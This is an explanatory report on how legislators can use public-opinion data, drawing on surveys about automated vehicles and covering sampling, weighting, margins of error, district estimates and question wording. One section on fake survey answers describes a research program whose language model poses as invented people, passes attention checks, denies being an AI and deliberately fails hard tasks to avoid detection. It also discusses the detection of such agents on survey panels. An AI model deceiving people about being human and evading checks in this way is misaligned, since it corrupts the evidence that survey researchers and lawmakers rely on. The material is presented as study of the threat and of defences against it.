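# Public opinion in the making of AI and transport rules: how legislators can use attitude data, with evidence from automated vehicles

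## What attitude data are and where they enter the making of a rule

Attitude data are systematic records of what people think, fear or want. Opinion polls are the most familiar kind, but the term also includes choice experiments, collections of social media posts, responses to government consultations and the findings of citizens' panels. Legislators who write rules for a new technology receive a good deal of this material, often from people who already favour a particular rule. Automated vehicles are a useful case for working out what legislators can and cannot learn from such data, because researchers have questioned the public about these vehicles for more than a decade and lawmakers are writing the rules now.

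### The vehicles and who makes their rules

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving for at least part of a journey. A human may sit at the wheel, ready to take over. The vehicle is driverless only when nobody on board has that job, and a robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers. Americans can already hail robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin and a growing number of other cities, but only about 7% of US adults had ridden in an automated vehicle by early 2026, according to Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*.

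Engineers use a finer scale from SAE International, a standards body, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but the human has to keep watching the road, so a level 2 car is not an automated vehicle. At level 3 the software does all the driving under certain conditions, and the human takes over on request. A level 4 vehicle needs no human within set conditions, and a level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere. Even specialists can confuse levels 2 and 3. In *Public concerns and connected and automated vehicles*, Lee and Hess (2022) put most current vehicles at level 3 and describe the human at that level as monitoring the driving, which is the human's task at level 2. Survey respondents are unlikely to do better, and someone who pictures a car with lane-keeping may well answer differently from someone who pictures a driverless taxi.

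In the United States, the federal government regulates the safety of the driving system, while states and cities manage road design, traffic rules and licensing, according to the transport research centre Eno. The national standards that a car must meet before a company can sell it were written for cars with human drivers. The US Department of Transportation has therefore proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as reported in Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Zoox, a robotaxi company, needed an exemption for its vehicle for the same reason. In July 2026 it obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

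States decide who may operate on their roads and on what conditions. For instance, a California state commission approved paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco in 2023. Cities control the layout of streets, parking and kerb space, but they can regulate the vehicles only as far as the state allows. In Great Britain, by contrast, a single Act that Parliament passed in 2024 covers both the vehicles and permission to run passenger services.

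In the United States, the division of authority over automated vehicles between the federal government and the states is in dispute. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would set federal safety standards and override state laws on these vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The law firm Sidley pointed out when the draft appeared in January 2026 that it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles. Meanwhile, states have gone ahead with their own rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and litigation, as described in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). So when a poll finds that people want "the government" to regulate driverless cars, it is not obvious whether the federal government or the states should act.

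### Kinds of attitude data

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many people, either drawn at random from the population or recruited from a pool of volunteers, who are usually paid. In a choice experiment, they offer hypothetical options, such as a cheap ride with a long wait or an expensive one with a short wait, and infer from the choices which trade-offs people would accept. Analysts of social media collect posts and use software to label each one positive, negative or neutral. A consultation is a public body's formal invitation for anyone to comment on a proposed rule. A petition is a demand that people sign. In a deliberative exercise, organisers select a group of citizens, give them information and time to discuss it, and record their views. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports on one about automated vehicles that the UK Department for Transport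 commissioned.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, ten of them on automated vehicles. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, 12.4% on experiments embedded in surveys, 8.4% on interviews and 4.4% on social media. The review also found that researchers use "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Strictly, acceptance is willingness to use a technology, while an attitude is only an evaluation of it.

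### Four things a survey can measure

The same muddle affects how people report polls on automated vehicles. At least four different quantities travel under the name of "public support".

1. **Willingness to use a vehicle.** Would you ride in one? The answers help to forecast how many customers a robotaxi company might find.
2. **Willingness to share the road with it.** How would you feel about driving, cycling or walking near one? This concerns everybody in a town where the vehicles run, including people who will never order a ride.
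3. **Support for allowing it.** Should these vehicles be on the roads at all, or on the roads of your town?
4. **Support for a particular rule.** Should companies have to report every collision, or should each vehicle carry a visible sign that software is driving?

A person can without contradiction give different answers about whether they would ride in a driverless car, whether others should be allowed to, and what rules should apply. Someone may refuse to ride and still think that others should be free to, or may look forward to riding but want strict crash reporting first. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults separately whether driverless cars should be allowed and, supposing they were, how willing they would be to travel in one.

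YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), an American poll from May 2026, covered all four: 36% had ridden in a driverless car or wanted to, 27% would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city that had them, 31% supported driverless taxis in their own town, and 71% wanted more regulation. A lobbyist for a ban and a lobbyist for a permissive law with strong reporting duties could each cite a figure from that poll. The 71% figure also doesn't show which rules respondents wanted. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), conducted in three Texas cities, was more specific. Between 80% and 83% of respondents backed compulsory reporting of collisions, and only 22% to 36% considered the vehicles safe.

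An individual's answers can differ from question to question, as the totals do. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 4,860 people in the UK at the end of 2021 and compared five of their answers: what first came to mind, whether the technology should be developed, why or why not, how comfortable they would be riding in an automated vehicle, and how comfortable they would be using the road alongside one. About 28% were negative on all five, 8% were positive on all five, and the other 64% gave a mixture. Respondents answered general questions more positively than concrete ones. For example, 52% favoured developing the technology, while 24% would be comfortable riding in it.

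Batur and Pendyala's survey of 8,567 US adults gives another reason to treat trust and the wish for oversight separately. People who had already ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but no less likely to want communities to have a say in it. Riding in one does not seem to remove the wish for oversight, so these figures give legislators no reason to expect demand for rules to fade as ridership grows.

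### The criticism of acceptance research

Academic work on public attitudes to automated vehicles has concentrated on whether people are willing to use them. In *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles* (2020), Cohen, Stilgoe and 15 other social scientists object that this treats the public as customers. They trace this focus partly to the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts uptake of a technology from how useful and easy to use people find it. Researchers had mostly applied the model to employees learning new tools inside an organisation. But most people will first meet an automated vehicle from the outside, on the street, as drivers, cyclists or pedestrians who did not choose the encounter.

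Evidence from the early years supports them. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reviewed 58 surveys from 2014 to January 2018. By its count, fewer than a third are known to have included anything on how people and automated vehicles would interact on the road. It compares this with a 2017 forecast in which level 4 vehicles made up 27.2% of the US fleet in 2035 and 43.2% in 2045. Even in that fairly optimistic scenario, most people would for years encounter the technology in vehicles that belonged to other people.

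The critics think the choice of questions reflects an assumption about the public's role. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), who both contributed to the Department for Transport's dialogue, describe a model in which awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance to adoption, so the purpose of engaging people is to move them towards adoption. The people building the technology often talk in the same way. Some of those interviewed for *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) described the public as a problem: bad drivers to replace, pedestrians who step out unpredictably, and sceptics to educate. Official language can lean in this direction too. The UK government's *Great Self-Driving Exploration* gives one reason for studying acceptability as helping to implement "the required policies", a phrase that puts the policies ahead of the public's agreement.

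Critics such as Cohen and colleagues suggest asking instead about jobs, land use, and the transfer of decisions on the road from drivers to software. Tennant and colleagues wrote their 2021 questionnaire for citizens rather than consumers, and found that 86% wanted it to be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. A legislator can act on that finding, which no question about willingness to ride would have produced. *The politics and imaginary of 'autonomous vehicles'* (2022) moved further from the poll format, using group conversations across Europe to collect values and visions instead of opinions.

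The criticism has lost some of its force since 2020. The American polls of 2026 described above cover pedestrians, permission and oversight, although the analysis that Pew Research Center (2026) published from its February survey of 5,119 adults still covers only whether people have ridden and how comfortable they would be riding. Acceptance figures are also useful in policy, because estimating congestion or lost bus fares requires some idea of how many people will ride. Cohen and colleagues concede that people imagine different things when they hear "automated vehicle", so their future reactions can't be mapped with certainty. Wider questions add to this difficulty, since a question about land use in twenty years' time requires more imagination than one about a taxi ride. Their remedy is to show people several possible futures and look for the principles behind the answers. That is sensible,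 but it produces reasons more readily than the percentages legislators tend to be asked for.

### Where the data enter

A rule passes through several stages, and attitude data that serve well at one may be nearly useless at another.

The first stage is deciding whether to act. Legislators need to know what troubles people and how much it matters to them compared with everything else they want from government (pollsters call this salience). Lee and Hess describe how American consumer organisations used polls to press for better regulation of automated vehicles, among them a 2019 survey by the American Automobile Association in which 71% of respondents were afraid of the technology. Such a figure can get a subject onto the agenda, but it doesn't show whether people want a ban, a slower rollout or labels on the vehicles. Mishaps can also prompt action, as they did with the federal work on how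 automated vehicles should behave in traffic that Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. Attitude data probably add most at this stage when officials and the public hold very different views. *An acceptance divergence?* (2022) found such a gap in the European Union, where policy documents were mostly positive about automated cars while the media and a large share of surveyed citizens were reluctant.

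Legislators must next choose the rule's specific terms, and a general measure of support helps little with that. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the terms for automated trucks and buses in the BUILD America 250 Act, a US transport bill. (Despite the title, a committee approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2, not the full House.) Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. A human would have to be on board when the load is hazardous or the passengers are mainly children. An expert committee would advise on how many vehicles one remote worker can be responsible for without reducing public safety. That number has to come from testing, because no survey can supply it. Attitude data can help decide whether a school bus needs an adult on board even if the software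 drives perfectly well, because that depends partly on what parents will tolerate. The safety standard is a matter for both testing and attitude data, because engineers can measure how safe a vehicle is but cannot determine how safe it should have to be.

The terms of a rule are often settled twice, first in the legislature and then at an agency. This bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to develop the safety standard, and US agencies generally have to invite public comment before they finish such a rule. A group that loses the argument in Congress can therefore try again during the comment period.

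To judge whether a bill can pass, politicians need to know who feels strongly, in which districts and in which party. National polls are poorly suited to this. YouGov's May survey had 1,112 respondents, fewer than three for each of the 435 House seats. Organised pressure is easier to see. The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House panel 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, had withdrawn her name and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The BUILD Act was still unfinished in November, when *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to abandon it. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that petitioners pressed Democrats to do so, and that the party's incoming transport leader in the House discouraged abandoning the bill.

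To learn what has changed since a law took effect, its reviewers need answers to the same question, asked in nearly the same words, from before and after. Few people plan for this. Tennant and colleagues can compare their results with four earlier surveys going back to 2015 because they kept their core questions stable. A legislature that wants to know in 2030 whether its law has made pedestrians feel safer has to start asking them before the law takes effect.

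### Following constituents or using judgement

How a legislator should use good attitude data for the right stage of rulemaking depends on a much older disagreement about representation. On the delegate view, representatives should act as their constituents would in their place. Their authority comes from those constituents, so the people who will share the street with a robotaxi have the best claim to decide whether to allow it. On the trustee view, constituents choose a person to study the evidence and decide on their behalf. Edmund Burke defended this view in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion.

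A member's district might oppose driverless taxis by 51% to 31%, the margin among American adults in YouGov's May survey. A member acting as a delegate would vote no, but would still have to decide which survey answer counts as the instruction. The same respondents who oppose the taxis also want more regulation, which presumes that there will be driverless taxis to regulate. A trustee who has read the crash statistics and finds them reassuring may vote yes, and then has to explain the vote and show that it reflects independent judgement rather than the companies' influence.

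A delegate needs an accurate count of constituents' views on the actual proposal, while a trustee has more use for the reasons behind those views, including dangers that people have noticed on their own streets and that engineers may have missed. The public also has opinions on how the decision should be made. In the survey by Tennant and colleagues, 66% said that self-driving vehicles should arrive only with the support of a clear majority. A delegate would treat that result as binding, while a trustee would treat it as one more opinion to weigh.

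## How a survey turns answers into a percentage

A survey estimates constituents' views from the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people. The pollster decides which population the result should describe, draws a sample from it, collects answers, weights them so that the sample resembles the population, and reports a margin of error. Mistakes can enter at every step, but the margin of error covers only how far chance in drawing the sample could have moved the result.

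### Population, sample and weights

Two typical polls of New York State from early 2026 surveyed different populations. Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll* (2026) covered 802 registered voters in January, and the Marist Poll covered 1,552 adults in February. The choice matters for a rule about city streets. New York City residents make up 41% of Marist's adults but only 30% of its registered voters, partly because Marist adjusts its regions for turnout. A legislator thinking about re-election may prefer the figure for voters, but robotaxis also affect pedestrians who aren't registered to vote.

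To draw a probability sample, a pollster selects at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all home addresses or phone numbers. Every member of the population then has a known chance of selection above zero. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in it. Many pollsters now combine the two. Siena reached 330 people by phone and 188 through a texted link, and got the other 284 from Cint, which supplies members of online panels. Cint also supplied 544 of Marist's respondents, so these volunteers made up about 35% of each poll.

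The people who answer never quite match the population. Siena's interviewers ask for the youngest person in the household and Marist's for the youngest man, presumably because young people are hard to reach. Weighting then corrects some of the remaining imbalance. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of a state's adults but only 40% of respondents. Each respondent without a degree then counts as 60/40 = 1.5 people, and each graduate as 40/60 = 0.67. Siena weights by age, party within each region, race or ethnicity, education and gender.

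Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. The design effect (deff) measures this loss of precision. When the weights average 1, as they do here, the usual approximation is the average of the squared weights: 0.4 × 1.5² + 0.6 × 0.67² = 1.17. A weighted sample of 1,000 is then about as precise as a simple random sample of 860.

### The margin of error

If a pollster could repeat the same survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this distance of the average result:

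margin of error = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the proportion who gave a certain answer. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. For Siena's 802 voters, a simple random sample (deff = 1) would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/802), or 3.46 percentage points. Siena reports a margin of 4.3 points, which it says includes the effect of weighting. The implied design effect is (4.3/3.46)², or about 1.5, so the 802 interviews give about the same precision as a simple random sample of roughly 520.

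Marist reports a design effect of 1.6. With n = 1,552, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but Marist reports 3.2. The difference comes from rounding. A design effect of 1.64, which rounds to 1.6, gives both the 3.2 points and the 5.6 points that Marist reports for the 505 adults who were planning to leave the state.

The margin of error grows quickly as the group shrinks. For a subgroup of 100 people, it is 9.8 points in a simple random sample and about 12 with a design effect of 1.5. If 40% of 100 rural respondents support driverless taxis, the true figure among rural residents could easily be 30% or 50%. Quoting results for such a small subgroup can easily mislead, even if the poll is otherwise decent.

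Measuring a change over time takes more respondents than making a single estimate. Siena found that Governor Kathy Hochul's favourable rating had risen from 43% in December to 49% in January. If both polls had a margin of error of 4.3 points, the margin for the difference is √2 × 4.3, or 6.1 points, so the six-point rise is just small enough to be explained by chance. Similarly, with a design effect of 1.5, reviewers of an automated vehicle law would need about 1,150 respondents in each of two surveys, one before the law and one after, for a five-point change in pedestrians' comfort to exceed the margin of error.

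### Estimating opinion in one district

To make up for the handful of respondents that a national poll has in each district, political scientists use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes as their standard approach to estimating opinion in states, regions and municipalities. The analyst first fits a model to the whole national sample that predicts people's answers from where they live and from characteristics that the census also records, such as age and education. The model yields a predicted level of support, y, for each type of resident in the district. The analyst then multiplies each prediction by the share of the district's population, π, that the census gives for that type, and adds up the results:

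district opinion = Σ π × y

Here is an invented example, for the question of whether driverless taxis should be allowed locally.

| Type of resident | Predicted support | Share of district A | Share of district B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Under 45, no degree | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 45 or over, degree | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| 45 or over, no degree | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| **Estimated support** | | **42%** | **34%** |

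The whole eight-point difference between the districts comes from the census. In a real model the predictions would also differ between districts, because the model includes an adjustment for each one. The adjustment weighs the answers of the district's few respondents against what the model predicts for such a district. The respondents' answers get a weight of roughly n/(n + σ²/τ²), where n is the number of respondents, σ² is the variance of individual answers (about 0.25 for a yes-or-no question) and τ is the typical difference between otherwise similar districts. If τ is five points, then σ²/τ² = 0.25/0.05² = 100, so four respondents get a weight of about 4% and 100 respondents would get 50%.

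This caution is sensible when districts with similar residents think alike, but it fails when a district differs for a reason the model leaves out, such as robotaxis already on its streets or a recent fatal crash. The MRP estimate then mostly reflects what people of the same age and education think elsewhere. A member for San Francisco should be wary of an MRP figure on robotaxis unless the model accounts for where they already run.

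*Bounding MrP* addresses another difficulty. The method needs to know how characteristics combine within the district. In district A, 60% of residents are under 45 and 50% have a degree. If the census gave only those two totals, the share of young graduates could be anything from 10% to 50%, and estimated support anything from 40% to 44%. That range is tolerable, but serious models use more than two characteristics, which can widen it.

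Faults in the national sample also affect MRP estimates. If the young graduates who answer surveys are not typical of young graduates in general, the estimate for every district with young graduates will be affected.

### Probability samples against opt-in panels

The best-known comparison favours probability samples over opt-in ones. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested three probability panels and three opt-in samples in the summer of 2021, with 29,937 adults in all, against 28 benchmarks from government data on topics such as voting, health and work. The probability panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in error was 11.2 points among adults under 30 and 10.8 among Hispanic adults. Nobody can run the same test on attitudes to robotaxis, because no official record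 of them exists. But a sample that misstates people's work and health may also misstate their opinions.

Probability samples also have a serious weakness, because hardly anyone responds. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of 1.8 points for a poll of 3,488 adults with a cumulative response rate of 3%, but the margin does not account for the other 97%. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put the response rate of the most rigorous American probability surveys at 1.6% to 3.4%, compared with 36% for telephone surveys in the 1990s. They think the few people who take part are very unlikely to resemble those who don't.

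Weighting doesn't reliably solve this. Suppose that in the earlier example, where 60% of adults but only 40% of respondents have no degree, 45% of graduates and 30% of everyone else would ride in a robotaxi. Suppose also that the people without degrees who answer surveys are unusually keen on technology, and 50% of them would ride. True willingness is 36%. The raw sample gives 47%, and weighting by education raises that to 48%, because it gives more influence to respondents without degrees, who don't represent their group. With other numbers weighting would have helped a little, but it could not have closed the gap between these respondents and other people without degrees. Opt-in samples have the same limitation. Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies for the finding that statistical adjustments to opt-in surveys don't consistently make them more accurate.

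Elections offer a partial check on survey accuracy. Enns and Marshall report that, of 355 polls of likely voters late in the 2020 presidential campaign, all 81 that used probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. In 2024 probability and opt-in polls came within about a point of each other, and which did better depended on which polls the analysis included. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds, while Pew runs a probability panel, so neither is neutral. Enns and Marshall fairly object that the opt-in samples in the 2021 comparison relied on simple quotas, and that two of them used marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources. Better opt-in panels are probably more accurate, but marketplace samples remain common, and Marist's online respondents also came from pooled panels.

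In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who directs the centre's methods, accepts that opt-in and probability-based polls may give similar results for all adults on a single question such as presidential approval. But opt-in polls have performed poorly on young adults and on rare behaviour. This is a problem for research on robotaxis, because few people have ridden in one. In Pew's 2021 test, about 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, apparently without regard to the truth. If 7% of the public had ridden in an automated vehicle and 8% of a sample said yes to everything, the poll would report about 14%, twice the true figure.

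### Fake answers from people and from software

Most of those indiscriminate yeses come from people who rush through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing these people from an opt-in sample of 11,114 Americans. One was to ask trap questions about things virtually nobody has done. About 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a nonexistent social media platform. The trap questions flagged 18% of the sample, and an automated screening service flagged nearly half. Both methods greatly reduced the number of people who said yes to nearly everything. The third method, matching respondents to a file of registered voters, made the problem worse, mainly because it removed honest people who had declined to give their names.

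Trap questions work because bogus respondents are careless. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers carefully. It uses a language model to answer as an invented person of a given age, education and state, and keeps the answers consistent. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and presented itself as human every time Westwood tested whether it would identify itself as an AI. It also declined nearly all the tasks that were too hard for a person, where a correct answer would have exposed it. For seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such answers could have changed which candidate was ahead.

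So few fake answers could have reversed those polls because they were nearly tied. In YouGov's May survey, opponents of local driverless taxis led supporters by 20 points, and someone would have to add more than 220 fake supporters to reverse that lead. Fake answers are therefore a greater concern when results are close. They are also a greater concern for questions asked in only one poll, because there are no other results to compare.

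Whether such programs are already answering polls in large numbers is in dispute. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that monitors its members, which Westwood didn't test. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. (*PNAS* rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a panel company.)

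Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents differ widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces did worst. But Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders can't check the tool because the company keeps it private. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41%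 of respondents failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be distracted humans, or humans who got help from a chatbot. The rate of fully automated answers on a given panel therefore remains uncertain, and it may change quickly.

Pollsters' defences vary in strength. Siena and Marist ask online respondents to follow explicit instructions, a kind of check that Westwood's program almost never failed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that tracking copying and pasting is a fairly reliable way to spot people who use a chatbot. The automated agents in that study often identified themselves as AI and refused to continue, but Westwood's program was instructed to pass as human, so such disclosures offer little protection against deliberate fraud. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*,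 Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through one survey and found no single check that reliably caught them all. The agents differed most from humans in the answers they wrote in their own words.

Recruiting by post is a stronger defence because nobody can join the panel without an invitation. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, while a member of its own panel who let an AI answer would earn about $22.

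### Simulated respondents

Some companies ask a language model to answer as various kinds of people would, instead of surveying the public. Unlike in cases of fraud, the pollster knows the answers are simulated, but the legislator who receives the results may not. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) say simulated answers can be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people receive it, but they regard replacing respondents as the riskiest of the core uses of AI in surveys.

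Tests of language models that simulate survey answers have given mixed results. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found similarities between simulated and human answers, while Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones. When researchers simulated German voters in the 2017 election, the results leaned towards the Greens and the Left. Simulations did better when researchers gave the model transcripts of long interviews with the people it was imitating, but researchers must first find and interview those people.

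Voting is also a favourable case because so much data on it already exists. A model has far less data on whether parents in a particular town would accept a school bus with no adult on board. It can still produce a plausible percentage without surveying any of them. Simulated answers may help to draft such a question, but they shouldn't count as evidence of what those parents want.

### What to ask before using a survey

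A legislator's office can check most surveys with a short email to the pollster. If it has time for only one question, it should ask how many people's answers went into the exact figure it plans to quote.

- Which population does the result describe, and does the rule affect the same people?
- Where did the respondents come from, and in what proportions? "Online" is not a sufficient answer. The office should ask for the name of the panel or marketplace.
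- Does the margin of error include the design effect? If it equals 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, it doesn't. For an opt-in sample the formula lacks its usual basis, since nobody knows the chances of selection.
- How did the pollster try to reach people who don't normally answer, and how close have its earlier surveys come to election results or official statistics? Enns and Marshall recommend asking this of every survey, whatever the type of sample.
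- If the figure is for one district, how many interviews took place there, and what does the model know about the district apart from who lives in it?
- How many humans answered, what did AI do, and who checked its work? Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues want pollsters to disclose this as a minimum.
- How many responses did the pollster remove, and why? It is also worth asking for a few dozen of the written answers and reading them.
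- What was the full wording of the question, and who paid for it?

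## How question wording and sponsorship change a poll's result

Changing the wording of a question can change a poll's result, even with a perfect sample. The effect is largest on subjects that people have thought little about, which for many people still include driverless vehicles. Sponsorship also matters, because the sponsor usually has a say in the questions and decides which answers to publish.

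### Answers with little behind them

In the 1960s, the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who answer poll questions have no opinion before the interview and make up an answer on the spot. He called these answers non-attitudes. He studied a panel of Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, so many people changed sides between interviews, in both directions, that Converse thought only a small group held real opinions and the rest answered as if at random. In a later experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third offered an opinion.

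John Zaller gave a less bleak explanation in 1992. He argued that most people hold several half-formed, conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. Someone asked about driverless vehicles might think of a grandmother who can no longer drive, or of a robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus. Where Converse is right about a question, many of the answers are noise, whereas Zaller's account implies that they contain information, though a different question would have brought out a different part of it. Zaller's account seems to fit driverless vehicles better, since people who have never seen one still know a good deal about traffic. Tennant and colleagues, in their review of 58 surveys, likewise argue that people make sense of the vehicles through what they already know, such as driving or technology in general.

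*Understanding Surveys of Public Sentiment Regarding Automated Vehicles* (Hassol, Perlman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 surveys for the US Department of Transportation. It cites consumer research in which preferences for a "really new product" also shifted with small changes in how researchers measured them. Weakly held views are still common. In a January 2026 poll of 600 Illinois voters, 58% were only somewhat in favour of allowing the vehicles, only somewhat opposed, or unsure (*IL Statewide Autonomous Car*, 2026, detailed tables). This group, which the pollster calls "soft", was smaller on heavy trucks, at 37%.

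### How the questionnaire moves answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In an experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. In a comparable group that heard the opposite statement, 57% agreed. A poll that asks people whether they agree that robotaxis are safe will therefore probably overstate confidence in the vehicles, and one that asks whether they agree that robotaxis are dangerous will probably understate it. Asking people to choose between the two statements avoids most of the problem.

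Earlier questions also affect later answers. In 1948, just over a third of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States when that question came first, but nearly three-quarters would when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Question order can also affect polls on automated vehicles. In RABA Research's *Texas Survey* (2023), respondents first heard that nearby states might allow vehicles on public roads "without a qualified driver present". The next question was how comfortable they felt about "you and your family" sharing the road with such vehicles. RABA Research's *Missouri Survey* (2025) put the same comfort question directly after one about the governor. A difference between the two results could therefore reflect the preceding question as well as the state and year.

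The answer options matter at least as much. Hassol and colleagues found that 44% to 47% of respondents were positive about using an automated vehicle when the survey offered a limited choice, such as yes or no, but only 21% to 26% chose one of the two positive answers on a five-point scale. Two Gallup surveys in their review show how this happens. In 2017, 25% said they were likely to use a driverless car and 54% said they were unlikely to. In 2018, Gallup asked about cars that regulators had certified, and combined people who would use one at once with those who would wait a while. This group made up 47% of respondents, and 52% said they would never want to use one. The negative share hardly changed, but people who would have chosen the middle of the 2017 scale seem to have been counted as willing in 2018. The mention of certification may also have raised the positive share.

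An explicit "not sure" option shows how many people have no firm view. When YouGov asked Americans how driverless cars would affect road safety, 19% expected a positive effect and 39% a negative one, but 26% chose "neither" and 15% were not sure. A question without those last two options would have pushed about four in ten respondents to one side or the other. Some people with a mild opinion will choose these options because it is easier, but for a technology that few people have used, that is probably a smaller error than forcing respondents to take a side.

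Surveys also differ in what they call the vehicles and how they describe them. One questionnaire in the review by Hassol and colleagues defined a fully automated vehicle as "a car in which the occupants have no control". They warn that describing only what the car lacks, and not what it can do, may bias people against it. Promotional descriptions can bias people in its favour. Tennant and colleagues mention a study that showed respondents a Google video promoting its car, and conclude that researchers have no agreed way to explain the technology without influencing the answers.

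### Two polls from Illinois

On 19 February 2026, *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (Miller, 2026) reported the results of two polls whose sponsors both wanted to slow the arrival of robotaxis in Illinois. ABATE of Illinois, which represents motorcyclists, was backing two bills, HB4789 and SB3308, that would let vehicles into a pilot project under conditions that included a state-designed driving test. The Teamsters, a union with many members who drive for a living, opposed a separate pilot bill.

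ABATE's pollster, Cor Strategies, interviewed 503 likely voters in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in Madison and St. Clair counties near St. Louis. It asked for their view of driverless taxis sharing the road, then described four possible safety reforms, and then asked for their view again. Cor Strategies' *XLN Waymo Survey* gives the full results:

| View of driverless taxis | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
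|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 13% | 12% |
| Somewhat favourable | 26% | 24% |
| Somewhat unfavourable | 27% | 19% |
| Very unfavourable | 22% | 35% |
| Unsure or no opinion | 12% | 10% |

ABATE reported totals of 38% favourable and 50% unfavourable before, and 36% and 54% after. (The first pair differs by a point from the sums in the table, presumably because of rounding.) "Very unfavourable" rose by 13 points, while "somewhat unfavourable" fell by 8. So few people seem to have changed sides, and most of the net change was among those who already disliked the idea and became more opposed.

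ABATE published only the totals, not how many people changed their answers, so it is hard to say whether the four-point rise in unfavourable views could be chance. When the same people answer twice, the margin of error for the change is 1.96 × √((s − d²)/n), where n is the number of respondents, s is the share who switched between unfavourable and any other answer, in either direction, and d is the net change. If 10% switched, the margin is 2.7 points and the rise is unlikely to be chance. If 25% switched, the margin is 4.4 points and the rise could be chance.

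The 13-point rise is too large to be chance, so a few minutes of this material can harden views, but the poll doesn't show which part of the material was responsible. Respondents heard about the reforms and also that Waymo's robotaxis had passed more than 20 stopped school buses. ABATE attributed the change to people learning that safety rules were not yet in place, but the school buses are at least as likely a cause. Repeating the question may also have signalled that the pollster expected a different answer. To separate these causes, the pollster would have had to assign respondents at random to groups that heard different things, including one that heard nothing.

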